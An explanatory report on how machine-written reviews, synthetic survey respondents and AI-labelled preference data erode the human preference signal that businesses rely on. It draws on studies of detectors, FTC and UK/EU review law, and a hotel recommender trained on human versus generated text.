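# What businesses lose when they train on machine-written reviews and preference data

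## What reviews and preference data record, and how model output enters them

Businesses learn what people want by asking them and by collecting what they volunteer. Customers rate products and write reviews, panels answer surveys, and people who test chatbots pick the better of two answers. Companies use these records to train the software that recommends products, to decide what to make and what to charge, and to shape how a chatbot replies. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt, can now write, polish or replace any of this material.

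A company that replaces human reviews and preference data with model output risks losing the human preference signal, the part of a data set that varies with what particular people want or value and so can reveal those preferences to whoever reads the data. This part can shrink even as the data set grows. The signal also matters for value alignment, the degree to which a system's choices match what the people it serves want and judge to be right, because a system that learns from data cannot pick up preferences the data no longer contain.

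### Ratings, reviews, survey answers and preference pairs

A star rating records how satisfied a buyer was, but not why. Recommender systems, the software that predicts which items a user will like, are trained mainly on ratings. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) studies a hotel recommender in which a neural network represents each user and each hotel as a list of numbers. The network uses these lists to predict the rating, from one to five, that a user would give a hotel, and training adjusts the numbers to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

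Review text gives the reasons for a rating. Two guests may both give a hotel three stars, one because of street noise and the other because of a rude receptionist, and the stars alone do not show the difference. The hotel recommender therefore also uses the latest reviews by the user and about the hotel, each converted into numbers that reflect its meaning. Product teams read the same text to find faults and unmet needs.

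People decide for themselves whether to write a review and what to write about. In a survey, the company chooses the question and, if it samples well, who answers it. It may ask people to rate how likely they are to buy a product on a scale of one to five. In a conjoint study, respondents choose between versions of a product that differ in features and price, and analysts use those choices to estimate what each feature is worth to buyers. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) treats understanding demand as central to this work, and companies use the answers to forecast sales, set prices and design products.

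A preference pair consists of two candidate answers and a label marking which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human judgments on chatbot answers. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The label doesn't show whether the rater cared about the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply, and finding that out requires many pairs.

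To get from pairs to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B rises with the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first answer scores one point higher, and to 88% if it scores two points higher. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. A reward model is trained on preference pairs to score new answers by how much people would like them. Training finds the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

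The formula loses information even when every label is human. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the short answer and 40% always prefer the long one. The fitted score for the short answer is then about 0.4 higher. The gap would be the same if every rater chose the short answer six times in ten, so the scores don't distinguish the two cases.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a language model. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example answers written by people. They then collect preference pairs on model-generated answers and fit a reward model to them. In the last stage, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to the earlier one, because the reward model only approximates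 what people like, and strong optimization for its scores can produce answers that score well only because of its errors. Human judgments affect the language model in this stage only through the reward model, so a preference missing from the pairs cannot influence the adjustment.

### Six routes for model output

Model output can enter at each of these points, with varying amounts of human contribution. Fake reviews are written without any genuine experience to report, and one seller can produce hundreds of them with a language model. In an AI-polished review, a customer drafts an account of a real purchase and a model rewrites it. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, Amazon and Trustpilot said they would allow AI-assisted reviews that reflect a genuine experience, while Yelp's guidelines require reviewers to write their own copy.

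For a platform-generated review, the site has a model write the text from ratings and product details, without any text from the customer. A site might do this out of public view to give its recommender some text about items that few people have reviewed. Ziv and colleagues simulated this by giving GPT-4o-mini a guest's scores (five for service, four for cleanliness and so on), the hotel's name, location and class, and the dates. In their simulation of polishing, they also gave the model the guest's own draft and asked it to make the text coherent and consistent with the star rating. That request could distort the review. If a guest gives four stars but complains at length about the lift, the model may play down the complaint to match the rating.

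*Reddit Reviews want to turn user discussions into easily digestible product reviews* (Oberoi, 2026) reports a related case from November 2026. Reddit has begun generating product reviews from its users' discussions, starting with around 10,000 products. Here the model does have people's own words to draw on, and the reviews link back to them.

Companies can survey synthetic respondents instead of people. A synthetic respondent is a language model told to answer as a described customer would, and a digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's earlier answers. A company that orders such a panel knows that a model wrote the answers, but it doesn't know when a paid human respondent pastes in a chatbot's reply. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 paid participants in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing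 and pasting. Signs of model use ranged from under 10% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The contrast between the platforms is more reliable than the exact shares, because each test group had only about 50 people and the researchers could not confirm with certainty who had used a model.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 38 of them to train machine-learning models. Forty-four had found model-written answers, and six of them had kept those answers in the data without treating them differently. The number who received such answers is probably higher, since the most experienced researchers reported them more often and some of the others may not have looked.

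In AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human rater in choosing the preferred answer, and the rest of the RLHF procedure stays the same. In the experiments of *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a version of the Llama model writes the candidate answers and a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, chooses the one it prefers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives scale as a reason why several widely used preference datasets have moved to synthetic data.

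### The limit on generated text

Text that a model generates from some inputs can contain nothing about a particular customer beyond those inputs and what the model had already learned. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data processing inequality:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

Here $X$ is what a customer experienced and wants, $D$ is everything the model works from (the prompt and whatever it retains from training), and $Z$ is the text it writes. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures, in bits, how much the text reduces uncertainty about the customer. The inequality holds because $X$ can affect $Z$ only through $D$.

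Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to training, with $D$ as the training data and $Z$ as the trained model. They point out that randomness does not overcome this limit. Setting a model to generate more randomly makes its text more varied, but the added variation is unrelated to the customer. They also use the inequality to explain model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when successive generations of models train on model output.

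Suppose a company sells a lunchbox to 1,000 people, and 100 of them give it two stars, 60 because of a new fault in the hinge and 40 because of the strap. The shop has a model write the 100 reviews from the stars and the product description alone. The model fills in what people generally dislike about lunchboxes, say leaks in 50 reviews, the size in 30 and the strap in 20. None of the reviews mentions the hinge fault. The average rating is still correct, but anyone who reads the reviews to decide what to repair will have the engineers work on the seal instead of the hinge.

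The model might sometimes mention a hinge, but it would do so equally often for a lunchbox with a sound hinge, so the number of mentions would not show whether the hinge was faulty. A genuine review that names the fault settles a 60–40 uncertainty about that buyer, or 0.97 bits by the formula. Even ten thousand generated reviews would settle none of it, because the model received the same two stars whether the fault was in the hinge or the strap.

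If someone tells the model about the 60–40 split, it can write 60 hinge reviews and 40 strap reviews, which matches the real totals. But it has to assign them to buyers at random, so only about 52 of the 100 buyers would get a review that names their own complaint. The company would know which part to fix but not which buyers to send a new hinge.

If a model polishes a customer's draft that mentions the hinge, the inequality allows the polished review to keep that detail, because it was in the input. Whether the review does keep it depends on the model and the prompt. The inequality limits how much information generated text can contain, but doesn't guarantee that the text will contain that much.

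New information can also come in from outside. Li and colleagues extend the formula to a pipeline with an external signal $S$:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

The added term is the information about $X$ that $S$ provides and $D$ does not. $S$ can be a proof checker in mathematics or a set of software tests in programming. For the lunchbox, $S$ would have to be something like a warranty claim or a buyer who corrects the generated draft.

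Synthetic data does improve models, and the program AlphaZero learned sophisticated strategies by playing against itself, even though the inequality, taken at face value, suggests that such data is worthless. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats this as a paradox. Part of the reason for the conflict is that the inequality does not account for the effort of computation. The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, and self-play turns what the rules imply into a form that a program can use. A customer's broken hinge cannot be worked out in this way, because no amount of reasoning from "two stars" and "lunchbox" leads to it.

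General knowledge is still useful, especially where real text is scarce. On Amazon data, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?*, found that language models generally predicted ratings better than older deep-learning recommenders for users with five or fewer past interactions. With more history, the older systems generally did better than language models that had no special training for the task. *Selecting User Histories to Generate LLM Users for Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (2025) reports substantial gains for newly listed products when simulated users supply the interactions that real users have not yet provided. These results are consistent with the inequality because tastes follow patterns, many of which a model has already learned. It can make a fair forecast for a lunchbox with no reviews from what lunchbox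 buyers usually like, but the benefit is limited to such patterns. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), a largely favorable study of simulated shoppers, describes their usefulness as limited to subjects that the model's training data covers.

It is less clear how much recommenders gain from review text. When Tan and colleagues removed all of it, the accuracy of predicted ratings often barely changed, and some systems improved. They suspect that the models fail to extract the information in the text. In the hotel data of Ziv and colleagues, by contrast, human text clearly helped, and generated text helped too, but less. Either way, rating accuracy is a poor test for the lunchbox maker, because a system could predict every two-star rating correctly from text that never mentions a hinge.

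### Three kinds of loss

The hinge is an example of a missing new fact, something true of these customers that neither the inputs nor the model's training implies. The same gap appears in surveys. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers with that participant's own. The synthetic answers were close to what is typical for someone with those attributes and only weakly tracked the actual person. Asking again did not recover these individual differences, and the variation between repeated runs was only 12% of the variation among people that their attributes leave unexplained.

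Reduced variety means the range of answers narrows, even when each answer is plausible on its own. The 56,593 human hotel reviews that Ziv and colleagues used contain about 193,000 different words. The polished versions contain about 103,000, and the neutral platform-generated ones about 18,000. Some of the lost words were presumably typing errors, but the emotional range narrowed too. In the survey data, Suchecki and Florès needed nearly ten independent patterns to describe how people's answers to 15 questions differed, but about five for the synthetic answers. This kind of narrowing first removes unusual complaints and small groups of customers with distinct needs.

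Systematic bias pushes many answers in the same direction. Generated hotel reviews were slightly more positive than human ones, and the two models that Suchecki and Florès tested were biased by different amounts. Such bias can be expensive. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5's estimate of what people would pay for a projector built into a laptop was about three times the human figure. The later GPT-4o came close to it, so a better model may remove this kind of error, but a company can only find out by asking some humans.

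Tigre and Souto also separate two causes of bias in synthetic panels. The panel may contain the wrong mix of customers, for example too many young city dwellers. A company that knows its real customer base can correct this by reweighting the answers, provided the panel includes enough of every group. The model may also generate answers that differ from what those customers would really say, which reweighting can't fix.

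Researchers detect all of these losses by comparing model output with human answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of synthetic survey respondents, warns that this comparison may fail. If people republish synthetic answers as equivalent to human data and developers train the next models on them, the human benchmark will also contain model output, and the gap that now reveals the losses will close even though the losses remain.

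## How many online reviews are machine-written, who can tell, and what the law forbids

To know what it loses to model output, a company first has to find out how much of its data a model wrote. Nobody knows the exact share for public review sites, because the text alone rarely shows who wrote it. Some researchers estimate it with a detector, a program that scores how likely it is that a model wrote a text. Others look for changes in reviews around the release dates of new models. Most detector estimates for Amazon and Yelp are a few percent. Detector errors could account for a large part of these estimates, and the ones that give dates cover only 2023 to mid-2025.

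An AI-polished review can describe a real purchase, and people can write fake reviews without a model. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 UK government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms were probably fake, counting those written by both people and machines. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) reports that Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake each year. Its automated systems find about 82% of these by looking for suspicious behavior such as coordinated posting. Neither figure measures how many reviews were machine-written.

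### What detectors find

Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling Amazon products through a detector sold by Pangram, the company that published the results. The detector flagged 909 reviews, or 3%, with high confidence. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others. Because so few reviews were flagged, they raise the overall proportion of five-star reviews by only about half a percentage point. The sample covers the reviews Amazon shows first on popular products, so it is closer to what shoppers see than to everything customers submit.

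Originality.ai, which also sells a detector, scored about 2,000 reviews from a random sample of 26,000. Gillham reports in *AI Content in Amazon Reviews* that reviews with at least 50% AI content had increased by about 400% since 2022. The article gives the 2022 level as 0.02, and if that means 2% of reviews, the level rose to about 10%, three times Pangram's figure. Both companies have a commercial interest in public concern about machine-written reviews, and the gap between their results shows how much an estimate can depend on the detector, the sample and the date.

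The two companies also report findings about Amazon's verified-purchase badge that can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The badge shows that the reviewer bought the product. Spero found it on 93% of flagged reviews and concluded that shoppers can't rely on it alone. Gillham found verified reviews 1.4 times less likely to contain AI text. To interpret the 93%, we need to know the share of all reviews that carry the badge. If that share is 95%, machine-written text makes up about 2.9% of verified reviews and 4.2% of unverified ones, a ratio of 1.4. The badge would then be a weak sign of human writing, though it would still be evidence that a purchase took place.

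Neither article gives a false-alarm rate, the share of human reviews that the detector wrongly flags. In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) ran the detector ZeroGPT on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera equipment, including many written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On Amazon, the detector flagged about 3% of reviews before the release and about 6% after it. On Yelp, the share rose from about 1.5% before the release to a peak of 3.5% in spring 2023, then fell to 2.3% by July. Some reviewers may have used earlier language models, but most of the flags from before the release were probably false alarms, so the pre-release shares give a rough estimate of ZeroGPT's false-alarm rate.

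With a false-alarm rate in hand, a simple formula corrects the flagged share:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

If ZeroGPT catches 90% of machine-written reviews and its false-alarm rate equals the share of pre-ChatGPT reviews it flagged, models wrote about 3.4% of the later Amazon reviews and 0.9% of the later Yelp reviews. The same correction could lower Pangram's result from 3% to about 2.3% if its false-alarm rate is 1%, and to almost zero if that rate is 3%.

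### Changes around model releases

Lerman and colleagues avoid detectors altogether. They collected 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 and identified ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a cheaper or more efficient model. Around each date they compared the week before with the week after. They did this separately for verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, and for unverified reviews, which are easier to fabricate. For any measure, such as the share of one-star reviews, the estimated effect is

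$$(U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}})$$

where $U$ is the value for unverified reviews and $V$ the value for verified ones. Subtracting the change in verified reviews removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a holiday or a widespread delivery problem.

After these dates, the share of one-star reviews among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The average rating fell by 0.017 stars. The effect was strongest three to five days after the event and came from new model releases rather than price cuts. Verified and unverified reviews had moved in parallel during the week before, which supports the comparison.

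Lerman and colleagues think firms are using models more to attack competitors than to praise themselves. They also point out that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake complaints, which would produce the same pattern. Another possibility is that dissatisfied customers use a new model to write up real complaints. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, and the text doesn't help much either. Lerman and colleagues expected generated reviews to be more alike, but found no significant change in similarity or length.

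The study therefore gives good evidence that unverified reviews change when models improve, but weaker evidence about what changes. It doesn't give a total for machine-written reviews, because those that a model would have written anyway appear in both weeks and cancel out, and the data exclude reviews that Trustpilot had already removed.

### Whether people and models can tell

Meng and colleagues showed 288 UK adults 25 human reviews of home and kitchen products from Amazon and 25 generated by OpenAI's o1 model. The participants correctly identified whether a review was human or generated 50.8% of the time, which is about chance level. They recognized 66% of the human reviews but only 36% of the generated ones. Their confidence had no significant relationship to their accuracy.

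Participants were more likely to mistake a human review for a fake when its star rating was higher. A moderator who removes reviews on instinct would therefore tend to delete genuine praise and leave invented complaints in place.

Seven language models did no better on the same reviews, with accuracies from 35.6% to 50%. Together they caught about 9% of the generated reviews. Grok-3 labeled every review real, which gave it 50%, and o1 identified almost none of the reviews it had generated. The test was small, with 50 reviews of one product category, and the models were general-purpose chatbots from early 2025, not trained for the task. Meng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model trained to spot generated reviews performed well, and other work in which detectors failed on text from an unfamiliar model. A business therefore can't assume that a detector that works on current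 reviews will also work on reviews from a newer model.

### What a detector removes by mistake

Even an accurate detector removes many human reviews when machine-written ones are rare. Suppose models wrote 3% of a shop's 10,000 reviews, and the shop's detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. If the shop deletes everything the detector flags, it removes 97 human reviews along with 270 machine-written ones.

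| | Deleted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Human | 97 | 9,603 | 9,700 |
| Total | 367 | 9,633 | 10,000 |

Of the 367 deleted reviews, 97 are human, or about 26%. The detector wrongly flags only one human review in a hundred, but human reviews outnumber machine-written ones by more than 32 to 1. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, only about 10 of 280 deleted reviews would be human. At the rates Knight and colleagues observed, and with the corrected shares above, nearly half of the flagged Amazon reviews and almost two-thirds of the flagged Yelp reviews from after ChatGPT's release would be human.

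Losing 97 reviews out of 9,700 could matter because the detector selects them by style rather than at random. Among Amazon reviews written before ChatGPT's release, those that ZeroGPT flagged had received more helpful votes than the others, even after Knight and colleagues controlled for length, star rating and tone. They attribute this to the writing style that the detector picks up. On Yelp there was no such difference. A shop that removes flagged reviews may delete some of the human reviews that other customers found most useful, and so may a company that uses a detector to filter training data.

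Deleting reviews flagged as machine-written also doesn't remove the fakes. Some of the 270 machine-written reviews come from real buyers, and the 9,603 human reviews left can include paid praise. Trustpilot's search for coordinated posting comes closer to checking whether reviewers had the experiences they describe.

### How readers treat reviews they suspect

Readers seem to discount reviews that look machine-written. In the data that Knight and colleagues collected after ChatGPT's release, reviews flagged as machine-written received roughly 4.6 fewer helpful votes on Amazon (about 0.14 standard deviations), where the average review has 6.5, and roughly 0.9 fewer useful votes on Yelp (about 0.17 standard deviations), where the average is 1.3. Gillham also found that reviews with higher AI scores received fewer helpful votes, but the correlation was only −0.06.

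Weaker reviewers might be more likely to use a chatbot, so Knight and colleagues compared individual Yelp reviewers before and after the release. Reviewers whose flagged share went up received fewer useful votes than before. The drop was among ordinary reviewers and was close to zero for members of Yelp's Elite program, whom Yelp vets each year. The Amazon sample was too small to give a clear answer.

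An experiment with 292 participants then tested the effects of a review's text and its label separately. Participants read either human reviews of Yelp businesses or versions that ChatGPT had rewritten. Regardless of the version, the researchers told each participant that either the customer or ChatGPT had written it. On a seven-point scale, human reviews labeled as ChatGPT's scored 2.5 points lower for authenticity and 1.3 points lower for helpfulness than the same reviews labeled as the customer's. Rewritten reviews labeled as the customer's scored about as well as the originals. Because ChatGPT worked from real reviews, this result applies to AI-polished reviews, not to ones a model makes up. The experiment also measured only how good the text seemed to readers, who could not know whether the rewriting had dropped a detail.

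In a second experiment with 587 participants, the label "edited by ChatGPT" lowered authenticity ratings by 0.7 points and "written by ChatGPT" lowered them by 1.3. When participants also read that the review described a verified in-person experience, both drops shrank to about 0.3 points, and the difference in helpfulness ratings was no longer significant. This analysis leaves out participants who didn't believe the verification, so it shows what verification could achieve if readers trusted it. Readers appear to object mainly to the possibility that nobody had the experience, and less to the use of a model.

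These votes are also preference data for a business, and sites use them to decide which reviews to show first. If the buyer of the faulty lunchbox polishes a complaint about the hinge and readers think it is fake, the complaint may move down the page even though the fault is real.

### What the law forbids

The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has had a specific rule against fake reviews since October 21, 2024. The notice that introduced it, *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), cites reports that AI tools make fake reviews easier to write as part of its evidence that such reviews are common. The rule's text, attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), forbids businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or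 what the reviewer's experience was. Businesses also may not buy reviews that they knew or should have known were false in these ways, or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative.

None of these provisions depends on whether a person or a model wrote the words. NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) gives AI-generated fake reviews as an example of reviews by someone who does not exist, and they are unlawful because there is no real reviewer. Spero's statement that leaving an AI-generated review is illegal under federal law is therefore too broad. FTC staff explain in published answers to businesses that ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for what they write, and that a site which merely hosts reviews has no duty to check whether they are fake.

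The rule also allows sites to delete human-written reviews by mistake. A business may not claim to display most or all of its reviews while hiding some because they are negative, but it may withhold reviews under criteria it applies equally to all of them, regardless of sentiment. A shop that deletes every review its detector flags would probably comply, even if people had written a quarter of the deleted reviews.

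Enforcement has been light so far. On December 22, 2025, FTC staff sent warning letters to ten companies, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes them as the agency's first public enforcement action under the rule. The FTC did not present the letters as formal findings, but warned of civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The template letter gives an example of misconduct that does not involve AI, in which a company paid employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and collected reviews from people who had never used its products.

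The agency has meanwhile withdrawn its main action against a tool for generating reviews. In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, from offering any service for generating reviews, after some of its users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The ban was for 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to review past orders that burden AI innovation. The commission under Ferguson then concluded, in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, that the original complaint had not shown a violation. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews, and it acknowledged that customers could legitimately use the tool to write a first draft and then edit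 it. Under this reasoning, whoever uses a tool to deceive is responsible for the deception.

European law puts more responsibility on review sites. Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has prohibited businesses from submitting or commissioning reviews that are not based on a genuine experience. It also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep them out. EU consumer law has banned fake reviews since May 2022, and traders may not claim that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. As in the United States, the test is whether the experience was genuine, so a customer may still use a model to describe it.

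### Polished reviews and text used only for training

An honest AI-polished review is therefore generally lawful. Whether the customer may post it depends on the site's policy, and Yelp's is stricter than Amazon's or Trustpilot's. The law is less clear when a business supplies the polishing tool. Suppose a shop's tool rewrites the lunchbox complaint and leaves out the broken hinge to make the text fit a four-star rating. The published review misdescribes what happened to the buyer, and one could argue that the shop helped create it. The hosting exemption applies only when a business merely hosts reviews, and FTC staff say it does not protect a business that wrote or bought them. A court would still have to decide whether the shop created the review and whether the omission was material.

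If the tool keeps the detail about the hinge but changes "it's fine" to "I love it", the rule probably doesn't apply. FTC staff say it covers misrepresented experiences, not opinions. But reviews are useful to product teams and for training recommenders in large part because they show how strongly customers like something, so a tool can distort that information without breaking the rule.

Synthetic text that a company uses only for training falls outside the rule because of how the rule defines its terms. A "consumer review" is an evaluation that a real or purported consumer submits and a site publishes, and a "testimonial" is an advertising message. Neither term covers reviews that a model writes for a site's recommender and the site never displays, preference pairs labeled by a model, or answers from synthetic respondents. The FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices could still apply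 if a supplier sold such data as coming from people, because that would deceive the buyer. A company that generates the data for its own use deceives nobody in this sense, and review law gives it no reason to check whether the data still reflects what its customers want.

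## A hotel recommender trained on human and on generated reviews

Ziv and colleagues tested how well generated reviews can replace human ones as training data. They trained the same hotel recommender on human reviews, on AI-polished versions and on platform-generated versions, and compared how well each predicted guests' next star ratings. Human reviews produced the best predictions, but both kinds of generated text came fairly close. This may be because the generated text was based on past ratings, which help to predict later ones.

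### Three versions of each review

The human reviews come from TripAdvisor and date from September 2002 to December 2012, so their writers had no access to ChatGPT. Ziv and colleagues started with 79,180 reviews. They kept English reviews by guests who had written at least five, about hotels that had received at least five. That left 56,593 reviews by 6,920 guests of 1,969 hotels, and 72% of the reviews gave four or five stars.

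GPT-4o-mini then wrote a polished version and a platform-generated version of every review. Both prompts included the guest's overall rating and aspect ratings (separate scores for things like cleanliness and service), but only the polishing prompt included the guest's own text.

The researchers used Sentence-BERT to measure how similar the reviews in each version were. It converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Another program labeled each of 1,000 sampled reviews with its dominant emotion, chosen from 28.

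| | Human | AI-polished | Platform-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between two reviews | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Emotion categories found | 22 | 14 | 9 |
| Different words across all reviews | 193,493 | 103,269 | 18,299 |
| Average length in words | 188 | 265 | 201 |

Most of this narrowing is invisible in a single review. Excluding common words such as "the", 87% of the words in the average human review were distinct, compared with 84% in the average platform-generated one. But the platform-generated reviews as a whole used less than a tenth of the human vocabulary. An employee who checks generated reviews one at a time would probably find them varied enough. The emotion counts are less reliable than the other measures because a single review can add a category.

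### How much accuracy the generated text loses

To predict a rating, the recommender combines its lists of numbers for the guest and the hotel with the latest reviews by that guest and about that hotel. Sentence-BERT turns each review into 384 numbers. One small network then condenses the numbers for the guest's reviews, and another condenses those for the hotel's. The recommender uses only reviews from before the stay, so it can't base its prediction on the guest's review of that stay.

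For the test, Ziv and colleagues held back each guest's most recent rating and trained on the earlier ones. They measured accuracy mainly by the root mean square error (RMSE):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \hat{r}_i)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rating a guest gave, $\hat{r}_i$ is the prediction and $n$ is the number of test ratings. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. If a recommender is wrong by half a star three times and by two stars once, its average miss is 0.88 stars but its RMSE is 1.09.

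They also tested how the recommender ranked hotels. For guests whose held-back rating was five stars, it ranked that hotel among 99 others the guest had not reviewed. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the guest's hotel comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth place, and 0 for anything lower. A random order would average about 0.03.

| Review text used | RMSE (lower is better) | Reciprocal rank (higher is better) |
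|---|---|---|
| None | 1.154 | 0.061 |
| Human | 1.014 | 0.078 |
| AI-polished | 1.029 | 0.067 |
| Platform-generated, neutral | 1.052 | 0.063 |
| Platform-generated, encouraging | 1.030 | 0.071 |
| Platform-generated, constructive | 1.037 | 0.068 |
| Platform-generated, critical | 1.038 | 0.071 |

Human text reduced the RMSE by 0.140. Polished text achieved 89% of that reduction and neutral platform-generated text 73%. Human text beat polished text by 1.5% and neutral platform-generated text by 3.6%. The average miss was 0.78 stars with human text and 0.82 with neutral platform-generated text. No individual guest would notice that difference, but Ziv and colleagues argue that it matters commercially, because accuracy gains of 1–2% have led to measurable business improvements at companies like Netflix and Amazon.

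Generated text kept much less of the benefit in the ranking test. Polished text achieved 35% of the improvement that human text brought, and neutral platform-generated text achieved 12%. Neither was significantly better than no text. Ranking may depend more on personal taste, since a recommender can predict a high rating for a hotel that pleases nearly everyone without knowing which guests would choose it. However, this is weak evidence about taste because all the ranking scores are low, perhaps because the network learned to predict ratings rather than choices.

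The significance tests compare errors guest by guest, but they don't measure how much the results would change if each network were retrained from a different random start. The gap of 0.015 between human and polished text is small enough for that variation to matter.

Ziv and colleagues also report business measures. With human text, the recommended hotels had more reviews and an average class of 3.81 stars, compared with 3.79 for polished and 3.76 for neutral platform-generated text. A platform may welcome that, but it doesn't show that the recommendations matched what guests wanted, since a higher average class doesn't help a guest who wants a cheap room.

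### Swapping the text after training

The researchers also trained the recommender on one kind of text and tested it on the other. The network trained on human reviews had an RMSE of 1.014 with human text and 1.011 with neutral platform-generated text. The network trained on platform-generated reviews had an RMSE of 1.052 with that kind of text and 1.041 with human text. Ziv and colleagues conclude that platforms should train on human reviews where they can, even if much of the text the recommender later receives is generated, and the results support that advice for this recommender.

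The same results cast doubt on how much the recommender used the details in human reviews. A platform-generated review can't report that a particular guest lay awake because of street noise, unless the scores imply it. If the human-trained network had relied on such details, replacing the human reviews with generated ones should have increased its error, but it didn't. The benefit of human text therefore seems to have come mainly during training. Perhaps varied wording kept the network from learning stock phrases that happened to go with certain ratings. Researchers could investigate by giving the trained network reviews by the wrong guests. If its error barely changed, the network would be making little use of what each guest wrote.

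The results for tone support the same conclusion. The encouraging prompt asked for a warm review that highlighted the best aspects of the stay, the critical prompt emphasized where it fell short, and the constructive prompt asked for both strengths and weaknesses. All three lowered the RMSE, and the encouraging tone closed 58% of the gap between neutral and human text. These prompts contained the same data as the neutral one, so the tone could not add any information about the guest. It may have made the scores easier for the network to pick up, for example by widening the difference between the text for high and low service scores. A larger vocabulary does not explain the gain, because the critical reviews had the largest vocabulary of the three and the highest error.

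Encouraging text also had almost the same RMSE as polished text (1.030 against 1.029), although only the polished reviews drew on the guests' own accounts. A company that looked only at RMSE would therefore not notice that its product team was losing accurate information about guests' stays. A critical version of a happy guest's review may describe problems the guest never had, and an encouraging version of an unhappy guest's review may hide real ones.

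### Text or ratings?

The no-text recommender received only the identities of the guest and the hotel. The generated reviews also reflected the guests' aspect ratings and, for the platform-generated versions, the hotel's class and location. Adding generated text therefore also gave the recommender data that the no-text version lacked, and that data could account for the entire improvement from 1.154 to 1.052.

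If a guest repeatedly gives two stars for cleanliness and five for location, GPT-4o-mini turns those scores into sentences about dusty rooms and a convenient address, and Sentence-BERT turns the sentences back into numbers. Each conversion can lose information about the guest, and by the data processing inequality neither can add any. A recommender that received the original scores directly might do just as well, without the cost of generating tens of thousands of reviews. Ziv and colleagues showed that the generated reviews helped, but they did not test such a recommender, so we can't tell whether the reviews were worth generating.

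Human reviews raise a similar question, because they also reveal how satisfied the guest was. Two more recommenders would help answer it, one given past scores alone and the other given the same scores plus the human text. The difference in their errors would show what the text adds to the scores.

The comparison between human and polished text is cleaner because the polishing prompt included the whole human review and the aspect ratings. The model therefore had at least as much information as the human review contained, yet the recommender did worse with the polished text. The rewriting may have removed or obscured something useful, perhaps because the prompt asked for text that matched the star rating. Some detail may also have been harder to preserve because the polished reviews were about 40% longer, but Sentence-BERT still represented each one with 384 numbers.

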